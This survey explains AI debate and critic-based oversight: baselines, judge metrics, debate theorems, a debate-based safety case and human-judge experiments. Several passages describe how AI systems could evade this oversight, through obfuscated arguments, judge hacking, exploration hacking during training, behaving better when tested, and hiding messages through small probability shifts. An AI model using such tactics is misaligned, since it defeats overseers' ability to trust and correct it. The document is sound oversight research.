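# Adversarial contestation as a check on AI claims

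## What contestation is and how its value is measured

Contestation is a procedure in which a party with an incentive to find fault challenges a claim before a judge decides on it. Courts have relied on it for centuries. AI safety researchers took it up as one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most of this work followed a 2018 proposal to have AI systems debate in front of a human.

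A manager who cannot read code asks an AI model for a program that calculates the staff's pay. The model returns the program with a note that it is correct, and the manager has to decide whether to release it. A trial run on last month's payroll would catch some errors and miss others. The manager can ask the model to explain its work, but cannot check the explanation either, and as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an explanation need not describe how the model actually reached its answer. So the manager might pay a programmer, or prompt a second model, to look for bugs and report back before the release. It isn't obvious that this would help, because the manager would then have two technical opinions and still be unable to check either against the code.

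### Roles and rules

Any arrangement of this kind has a claim (here, that the program is correct) and three roles. The proposer is the AI system that makes and defends the claim. The critic, an AI or a human, examines the claim and may argue against it. The judge, a person or a weaker model standing in for one, knows less than the other two and decides whether to accept the claim. In debate, the best-studied form, two parties argue before the judge, normally for opposing answers.

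Debate rules differ a good deal, starting with who picks the sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned two debaters to two answers, one of which was correct. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added "open debate", where one debater defends the answer the model itself would give and an opponent has to defend the other. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the proposer write its own solution and the critic decide whether to agree with it.

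If a critic must always object, the fact that it objected carries no information, so the judge must weigh the content of the objection. When the critic is allowed to agree, its agreement counts as evidence, though only as far as the critic is competent and honest. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for both kinds of critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their "Honest Broker" confirms a correct solution and attacks only errors that change the answer. Their "Incentive-Aligned" critic never concedes. If it finds no error, it points the judge to the step that most deserves attention, on the reasoning that it may have missed something.

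Designers must also decide who speaks last. The same researchers compared a format that ends with the critique and one that gives the proposer a rebuttal. Other formats avoid the choice by having both sides write at once. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous opening statements and then alternating turns. They withheld each speech until both were submitted, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer and the delay would have revealed which side was wrong.

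The last thing to specify is what the parties and the judge can each see. Many experiments have an information asymmetry, meaning that the parties can see evidence the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters a long story and showed the judge only the arguments and short verified quotations. The manager, by contrast, can see the code but is less skilled than the parties at understanding it. Supplying a missing passage is a different task from explaining one the judge can already see, so a critic's success at the first is weak evidence about the second. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both kinds of task for this reason.

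### The ladder of access

A critic's chances of success depend heavily on how much access it has to the proposer. At the lowest level, it sees only the answer. The next level adds the model's reasoning (the text the model writes on the way to an answer, often called its chain of thought) and the source material on which the answer rests, which for the payroll program is the code, the specification and the test results. The third level adds activations, the numerical states inside the network while it processes an input, and weights, the parameters set by training. The highest level adds the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, notes that auditors with access to weights, training procedure and source code typically still do not get the training data.

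Black-box access means being able only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access means being able to read or change its internal activations or weights. Usage varies somewhat. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts raw reasoning as part of black-box access. It also adds a grey-box level between the two for examiners who get partial views, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each word, or who may train the model further on their own data. It treats the time an examiner gets as a separate dimension, and information about training data and deployment as another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) calls such contextual information "outside-the-box".

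The case for giving examiners deeper access to a model rests on what the model does not write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it. An examiner can read this suspicion if the model writes it into its reasoning; otherwise, only the activations might show it. To find out whether the suspicion affects behaviour, the examiner has to edit the reasoning or suppress the internal state and watch what changes. Apollo Research runs such evaluations for AI companies and so has a stake in the argument, but that does not affect the logic. Charnock and colleagues list risks of deeper access, including leaks of trade secrets and theft of weights.

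The upper rungs help the critic far more than the judge. A manager who cannot read code cannot read activations either. The manager therefore has to rely on the critic's report of what the activations show, which shifts part of the trust problem from the proposer to the critic.

### What to compare a result with

Suppose a judge who hears a critic gets 65 out of 100 decisions right. To tell whether the critic helped, we need to compare that score with how the judge would have done otherwise, and there are several possible baselines.

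The simplest baseline is the judge alone, with no help from the stronger model. This comparison is fair when the judge can see the evidence. When the evidence is hidden, the judge is close to guessing, so almost any procedure that passes along some of the evidence will look good. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also tested a judge who could read the source article.

The next comparison is with a judge who defers, accepting whatever the model says. If the model is right 70 times in 100, this judge is too, with no effort. Compared with deferring, the critic who brought the manager to 65 has done harm. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that every oversight procedure should be compared with deference in this way. People tend to trust machine output and to favour evidence for what they already believe, so a judge who knows the model's answer may start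 deferring without meaning to.

In consultancy, a single AI argues to the judge, who can usually ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced the standard version, in which the consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They meant it as a worst case of current training practice, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. A consultant that lies half the time makes that danger explicit and gives researchers equal numbers of honest and dishonest cases to study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) still uses one-sided consultancy as its baseline.

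In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers instead of an assigned one. This is close to the manager's real position, since a deployed model gives its own answer and defends it. It is also a much harder baseline to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% under assigned consultancy, but matches the model's own accuracy under open consultancy, which is 70% in this example. A debate that yields 65% beats the first score by fifteen points and falls five points short of the second. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time.

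Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), the post that proposed the baseline, made a stronger claim for it. Roger's version trains the AI to pick a side and justify it as convincingly as possible. If the true side is easier to argue convincingly, even an AI that wants to mislead earns the most reward by choosing the truth. The claim depends on that condition, and a commenter replied that consultancy gives no reason to expect it to hold. Someone can write a plausible case that the square root of three is irrational and another that it is rational, and a non-expert who reads only one of them may accept either. A judge who sees both has to choose between them. Later experiments that use the name mostly leave out the training, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge of their own, so their open consultancy is easier to beat than the version Roger had in mind.

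Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks its answer and the judge always defers to the model. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust can outscore any serious procedure that relies on a weak judge, yet it provides no oversight. If the model became dishonest, the judge would still accept its answers. Average accuracy is therefore too coarse a measure, and different kinds of error need to be measured separately.

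### Measuring a judge

In this example, three judges assess the same 100 answers from a model, 70 right and 30 wrong. The first accepts every answer, the second decides by coin toss, and the third checks the answers, imperfectly, with help from a critic. The numbers are invented, and those for the coin-tossing judge are expected values.

| | Accepts everything | Tosses a coin | Checks imperfectly |
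|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (a) | 70 | 35 | 50 |
| Right answers rejected (b) | 0 | 35 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (c) | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected (d) | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the judge accepts (c), and a false rejection is a right answer that the judge rejects (b). The judge who accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 30 out of 30 and a false rejection rate of 0 out of 70. The checking judge's rates are 10 out of 30 and 20 out of 70. Both judges have the same accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, at 70%, even though only the checking judge caught any wrong answers, 20 of the 30.

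The F1 score is stricter. For the verdict "right", it is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge accepted, which equals 2a / (2a + b + c). The judge who accepts everything gets 140/170, or 0.82. For the verdict "wrong", the score is 2d / (2d + b + c), and that judge gets zero for never rejecting an answer. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, here 0.41. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because one-sided argument tends to make judges agree with the proposer, and a judge can score well on accuracy by defaulting to a single verdict.

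Macro-F1 has an awkward property, visible in the middle column. The coin-tosser scores higher than the judge who accepts everything, and neither knows anything. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this. It is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to +1, when every verdict is right, with 0 for a coin flip. The formula gives zero divided by zero for a judge who accepts everything. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the empty cells with a very small number and show that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks. This is the sensible score for a judge whose verdict never depends on the case. They recommend MCC over accuracy and F1.

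Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use MCC to detect judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right. As a proposer learns to do this, the judge approves its answers more often, but the correlation between verdict and truth falls. A critic can also hack the judge by getting good answers rejected, and MCC detects this too.

No single score can determine how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a false acceptance puts a faulty payroll program into use, while a false rejection delays a sound one. When verdicts serve as training rewards, Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as the worse error, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards. But Zhang and colleagues show that a longer review, which lets fewer false claims through, also gives true claims more chances to be wrongly rejected. If a reviewer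 gets one check in fifty wrong, and any wrong check leads to rejection, a true claim that must pass twenty checks is accepted only about two times in three.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the proposer's incentive to be honest instead of the judge's verdicts. Their agent score difference is the log of the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the log of the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the AI argues for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, a modest incentive for honesty. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since they come from separate conversations and a gullible judge may believe both answers. The measure assumes that a model told to lie does so about as well as one that lies without being told to.

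### Discussion and voting among models

The AI literature also uses "debate" for methods in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise and take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish these methods from debate before a judge. The voting methods aim to improve the group's answer. No model has an incentive to find fault or has to persuade a less knowledgeable outsider, so an error that all the models share can pass unchallenged. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* pools the verdicts of several judges, but this is still contestation because the debaters do not vote.

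A critic is useful to the manager if it helps them reject more of the bad programs without losing too many good ones, compared with deciding alone, deferring to the model or hearing only the model's own case. The evidence comes from mathematical proofs about idealised debates, experiments with human and machine judges, training runs against an opponent, and audits in which one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it. Older evidence from courts and psychologists covers rival experts, cross-examination and the right to confront what the other side presents.

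## What the mathematical proofs show

Theorists who study debate ask what a weak judge could learn from two capable debaters who both play as well as possible. Each theorem holds only under its assumptions, and the first theorem required strong ones. Most of the work since 2018 has tried to weaken those assumptions.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards winning. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

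The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a choice of holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge a new fact, and the debate ends when neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali, but if both debaters are strong, the line of argument they chose is evidence about the ones they left out. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves in a Go game can still learn which of two professionals is probably better by watching them play once.

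Whether lying really is harder depends on the people and the questions, as they acknowledge. Their theorem concerns an idealised judge, an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater may hand it a piece of evidence x to check, it can also settle the questions in NP, where the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. A critic who replies with y extends this to questions of the form

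∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that some opening x survives every possible reply y. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such problem. The theorem is then short: for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

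Irving and colleagues call this result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result shows that a weak judge need not limit the procedure. Like economists' models of rival advocates, it assumes that both sides play as well as possible, which here may require unlimited computing power.

The same paper reports a small demonstration with images, now mainly of historical interest. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, one claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates in which six pixels were revealed. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate,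 because the judge in a debate chose between two digits instead of ten, and an honest debater picked half the pixels. The debaters were not trained and used no language. A search procedure with full access to the judge chose their pixels. The honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four when the dishonest debater did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

### Halving a long argument

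A judge can settle a dispute about a long computation by looking at very little of it. Suppose the payroll program pays 1,024 people and adds their wages to a running total, one person per step. Everyone earns £2,500, so the right total is £2,560,000. The program wrongly adds £3,500 at step 700, so the proposer claims a total of £2,561,000. The judge has time to check one addition against one contract.

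In round one, the proposer states the running total after step 512 as £1,280,000. The critic agrees with that figure, so it places the error in steps 513 to 1,024. In round two, the proposer gives the total after step 768 as £1,921,000. The critic knows that it should be £1,920,000 and names steps 513 to 768. Every round halves the disputed stretch, and since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, one step remains after ten rounds. By then the proposer has stated totals of £1,747,500 before step 700 and £1,751,000 after it, which implies a wage of £3,500. The judge looks up that one wage, sees that it is £2,500 and rejects the claim.

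Lying about the midpoints does not help the proposer, because the disputed stretch always begins with a total that both sides accept and ends with one that the critic knows to be wrong. Whatever figure the proposer gives for the middle, at least one half will also begin with an accepted total and end with a wrong one. If the original total is right, an honest proposer gives right figures throughout, and a critic who objects ends up pointing at a correct step. The number of rounds grows slowly, from 20 for a million steps to 30 for a billion.

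This depends on the critic knowing the correct total at each midpoint. In the payroll case, the critic can calculate those totals. A critic that had to guess which half was wrong would need to guess correctly ten times in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions under rules like these. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as giving evasive answers and changing the meaning of words partway through, but not for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few fatal flaws that neither debater can locate. Even a critic who is certain that the conclusion is false can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

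Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, without revealing its factors, but the proposer claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into 1,024 ranges and asserts of each range that it contains no factor of N. The critic knows from the fast test that exactly one of these assertions is false. To identify it, the critic would have to narrow down the factor's location, and RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible. So the critic guesses which half of the ranges contains the factor, then which half of that half, until one range is left. Even if the judge could search that whole range, the critic would arrive at a true assertion in 1,023 debates out of 1,024, and the proposer would win. Access to the proposer's activations would not help the critic, because the proposer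 does not know where the factor is either.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool anyone for long, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why nobody should expect to find the factor. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every question they studied. In their recipe, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and, if accepted, support the answer. The debater then defends the subclaim with another one chosen the same way, and keeps repeating this. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

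Letting the critic win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere would not solve the problem, because a dishonest critic can say the same of an honest argument, and honest arguments are often just as long and fragile. In one of the physics examples, the honest argument already had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to decide correctly. If each of 1,024 steps is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance of all of them being right is about 36%. A judge who samples a few steps will probably find them correct whether or not the argument is sound.

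*Debate update* concludes that a judge can rely only on arguments in which a random search would turn up a flaw if there were one. Such arguments are either short or so robust that they fail only when many parts fail. When the debaters have limited computing power, debate can therefore settle roughly what they could have checked in full, rather than everything in PSPACE as hoped. *Debate update* describes cases of obfuscation but does not estimate how often it would arise between AI systems.

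### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making the proposer write everything out. "Doubly-efficient" means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge needs far less time than the debaters.

They model a task as a set of instructions, M, that takes T steps to carry out. Some of the steps call for a human judgement, which they represent as a query to an "oracle" O. The basic protocol has three moves:

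1. The proposer writes down the result of every one of the T steps.
2. The critic accepts the record or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and no other.

The theorem shows that this protocol gives the right verdict on any yes-or-no question that M can decide in T steps with queries of length l. The debaters run in time O(T log T), the judge runs in time O(l log T), and the protocol needs O(1) human judgements. The O means "up to a constant factor", so the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. The full result uses cross-examination, in which each side questions copies of the other that cannot see the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version without cross-examination, which uses the halving method and requires more work from the judge when the computation needs more memory.

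Obfuscation fails here because the critic can check the whole record. If the record has 1,024 steps, the critic reads all of them and identifies the faulty one. A liar who claimed that N was prime would have to list every candidate divisor, and no computer could finish that list.

But people disagree, so a realistic oracle gives varying answers. The 2018 paper also left a related problem unsolved. In a process with random steps, a dishonest proposer can choose random outcomes that each look plausible but lead to a very improbable final result. The 2023 protocol for noisy judgements prevents this by having the two debaters generate each random number together. At every step t, the proposer states a probability p̂ₜ that the result will be "yes", and the shared random number then determines the result. The critic may stop the debate at any step and dispute p̂ₜ. The judge then gathers human answers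 to that question and compares their average with p̂ₜ.

One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning. The proposer leaves out a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a human would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters examine only that study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The guarantee for noisy judgements needs an extra condition, because many tiny errors could add up over a long task. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

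|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any single query)

Under this condition, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking a majority vote over repeated debates widens the gap. The judge needs O(K²) human judgements. The researchers also wrote this theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

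A constant number of human judgements can still be large. In the protocol as printed, the judge draws 192 d² log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, that is about 20 million human answers about one step. The constants in the Lean version differ, and the theorem is about how the number of judgements grows. If K rises as fast as the square root of T, the saving disappears.

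The more serious restriction is that every argument must have a complete written form that a patient human could check. A model that recognises the right answer from patterns in millions of examples may have no such argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also leave open what happens if the human answers are systematically wrong on some questions, or if the debaters predict those answers imperfectly.

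### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol lets debaters go back to exploring a small part of a large argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the critic's job. The critic no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the proposer then has to show that these estimates are off. (Their names for the two roles are "prover" and "estimator".) A round goes as follows:

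1. The proposer breaks the current claim into q subclaims that together settle it.
2. The critic assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The proposer picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round, and in the last round the judge decides the remaining claim directly.

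In each round the proposer earns

weight × direction × (new value − old probability)

and the critic loses the same amount. The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The old probability is the one the critic gave the current claim a round earlier. The new value is 1 or 0, according to whether the claim comes out true when the protocol draws the truth of its subclaims at random from the critic's latest estimates. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of this draw. The weights grow from round to round, so that a critic who lies at first and is honest later loses more at the end than it gained before. The proposer also earns a small initial sum if its answer agrees with a draw from the critic's first estimate.

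For example, an argument might have 1,024 steps and a single flaw that nobody can locate. The critic says that the conclusion is certainly false and that each half has a 1/2 chance of containing the flaw. These claims are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing by attacking them. The proposer picks a half, and the critic gives each quarter within it a 1/4 chance of being flawed. After ten rounds, the critic gives a single step a 1/1,024 chance of being wrong. The judge checks that step and finds it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024, as often as the critic predicted, so the proposer's expected gain is zero whichever direction it chooses. Under the halving rules, the same dishonest proposer won 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

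The main theorem has two parts. Here A(x) is the proposer's answer to question x, L(x) is the right answer, and d is the depth of the debate.

- **Completeness.** If an honest proposer can answer every subclaim, and its argument is ρ-stable, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any critic whatever. The conditions may fail on a small share of questions.
- **Soundness.** For every proposer there is a critic, with not too much more computing power, that holds the proposer's average payoff to at most P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is as small as the critic's extra effort allows.

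A proposer that always gives the wrong answer therefore earns at most η, however well it hides its mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this bound to derive a result about training. Suppose the proposer settles on a strategy, the critic adapts to it, and neither can then improve by more than a small margin. If the stability and knowledge conditions hold on nearly all questions, the proposer answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, for a small ε fixed in advance.

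The proofs depend most on the assumption of stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the main conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority was lost, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The June 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. The definition given here is the corrected one from the July 2026 version.

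The payroll total is a much worse case. It has ten layers of pairs in which both members must be right, so ρ = 2 at each layer, and an honest proposer's guaranteed payoff is 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. That is no better than the odds of a guessing critic in the halving game, and training would need thousands of debates to detect the signal. If each claim instead rests on three pieces of evidence, all true, any two of which would be enough, then ρ is 1.5, and ten layers can cover 59,049 pieces of evidence with a guaranteed payoff of about 1 in 86. The protocol suits a conclusion with plenty of overlapping support, but does little for a long chain in which every step must be right. Mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, and the researchers suggest having the debaters write them in Lean instead.

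When a true argument is unstable, the honest proposer may lose, but a false argument does not win. In the terms used for the manager's judges, the protocol avoids false acceptances but allows false rejections. Beth Barnes objected to this trade-off in the discussion beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the work. She praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve her original examples. In her view, the difficulty had always been to recognise the honest arguments among the suspicious-looking ones, and a judge who ignores every suspicious argument is already safe. She also saw some hope, because her recipe for obfuscation might not work for arbitrary claims, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that nobody knows whether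 most questions have stable arguments.

The critic needs "not too much more" computing power only if the proposer breaks each claim into very few parts. The bound on the critic's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The critic must also be able to draw on everything the proposer knows. Irving noted in the same discussion that the guarantee no longer holds if the proposer is a stronger or very different model, which is likely when a manager uses a cheaper model to check an expensive one.

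The proof shows only that a good critic exists. It builds one by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them wherever the proposer could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. Only experiments can show whether ordinary training finds such a critic, and one attempt to train language models on the protocol did not support the theory.

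### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's burden in bits. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits of the input and the transcript that the judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

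where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the addition of a fixed table of helpful information for each input length. So if debate can settle a question efficiently at all, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input.

The method resembles the three-move protocol of 2023. The proposer writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and the critic names one gate. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, but that is the minimum for a question that depends on the whole input. If the circuit has n² gates for an input of n bits, their bound allows 43 bits for the same input, which is still very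 little.

These debaters have unlimited computing power, so a critic can always find the faulty gate and obfuscation never arises. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic figure holds when the debaters' power is limited. It does show that the amount a judge can read is not what makes debate hard.

### Hidden aims in an honest transcript

All the results so far concern the verdict, but a debater may have many honest ways to win and can choose among them to serve some other purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe can win with true evidence while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance, a question nobody asked it to address.

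They prove a version of this for the noisy-judgement protocol of 2023, which has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities because human answers vary. Let Q be a hidden fact that is either +1 or −1. The debater estimates each probability honestly and then shifts it by Δ in the direction of Q. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the chance of winning stays within two percentage points of what the underlying computation implies. The information about Q in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about Q. With K = 1, and hence d = 150, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. Shifts that are individually undetectable can therefore convey a clear message over a long enough debate.

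Holland and colleagues measure the information in the transcript. They do not show that a judge would notice it or come to believe anything false, so the theorem establishes only an opportunity for manipulation. Their partial remedy lets the critic also challenge the average error over the last W steps. A debater who uses a persistent shift of 1/(d√W) or more then wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/(16d), but catching a shift half that size requires a window four times as long, which means more work for the judge. Because the check uses the average, a debater who varied the direction of the shifts according to a pattern could presumably evade it.

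### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show if debate training were its main safeguard. In the setting they consider, an AI agent does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

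The argument has four main claims: training has taught the models to play the debate game nearly as well as possible; nearly optimal play gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases; that error rate does not rise during use; and a system with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The table breaks these down and updates the status of the theorem for prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished when the sketch appeared.

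| Premise | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal debaters of feasible size exist | Prover-estimator theorem | Proved, if arguments are stable |
| Training has settled down | Rewards stop improving | Empirical |
| It has settled near the best possible play | Weak analogy with small, fully listed games | Open |
| Near-optimal play gives almost the same answers as an exhaustive debate | Prover-estimator theorem | Proved, if arguments are stable |
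| An exhaustive debate would find the truth | Theoretical arguments, with known gaps | Open |
| Human verdicts have little systematic error | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Empirical |
| The model that stands in for human judges copies them faithfully | Tests of whether it is capable of deception | Empirical |
| Small errors do not change the outcome (stability) | None yet | Open |
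| The error rate stays low during use | Continued debate training | Empirical |
| That error rate cannot cause serious harm | Threat modelling and calculation | Empirical |

"Empirical" means that experiments or observation could settle the premise, but few such experiments exist. Both proved premises depend on stability, and the sketch contains no evidence for it.

The premise of near-optimal play could fail through what UK AISI, the government institute whose alignment team wrote the sketch, calls exploration hacking. A model might avoid trying certain strong moves during training, such as a counterargument it would rather hide from humans, so that training never reinforces them. The debate would then look finished when it was not. The team lists several ideas for detecting this, such as training the critic further against a fixed proposer to see whether the proposer's reward collapses,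 but says nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

Even an exhaustive debate, in which judges hear every argument and every reply, could fail. Some truths may have no step-by-step justification. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, which judges who see only single subclaims would miss. Random human errors average out over training, but shared biases do not, and UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

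The last premise makes the rest less demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes 200 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad. It will take about two bad actions, and the case holds if sabotage would need many more than that. The calculation allows for deliberate errors, because the team assumes that every error does the greatest possible damage, but it also assumes that separate runs do not work together. The team notes that the premise could fail through subtly misleading but technically true statements spread over a long period, and Holland and colleagues later showed that similar behaviour is compatible with winning. UK AISI does not think that anyone can yet make a strong argument along these lines. The sketch also would not cover a system that could do great harm with a single mistake, because retraining would come too late.

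## Experiments with human judges

UK AISI's safety case assumes that human verdicts have little systematic error. Since 2022, several groups have tested this by asking people to judge debates on questions with known answers. The effect of debate on judges' accuracy ranged from no benefit to a gain of almost 30 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the judges could see and what the researchers compared debate with.

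### The first experiments

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A follow-up with two turns did not help either.

Michael and colleagues got the first positive result a year later, with debates about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. Judges picked the right one of two answers in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.

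When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Part of the reason is that GPT-4 lied badly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose its lies. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 60% when a human consultant did.

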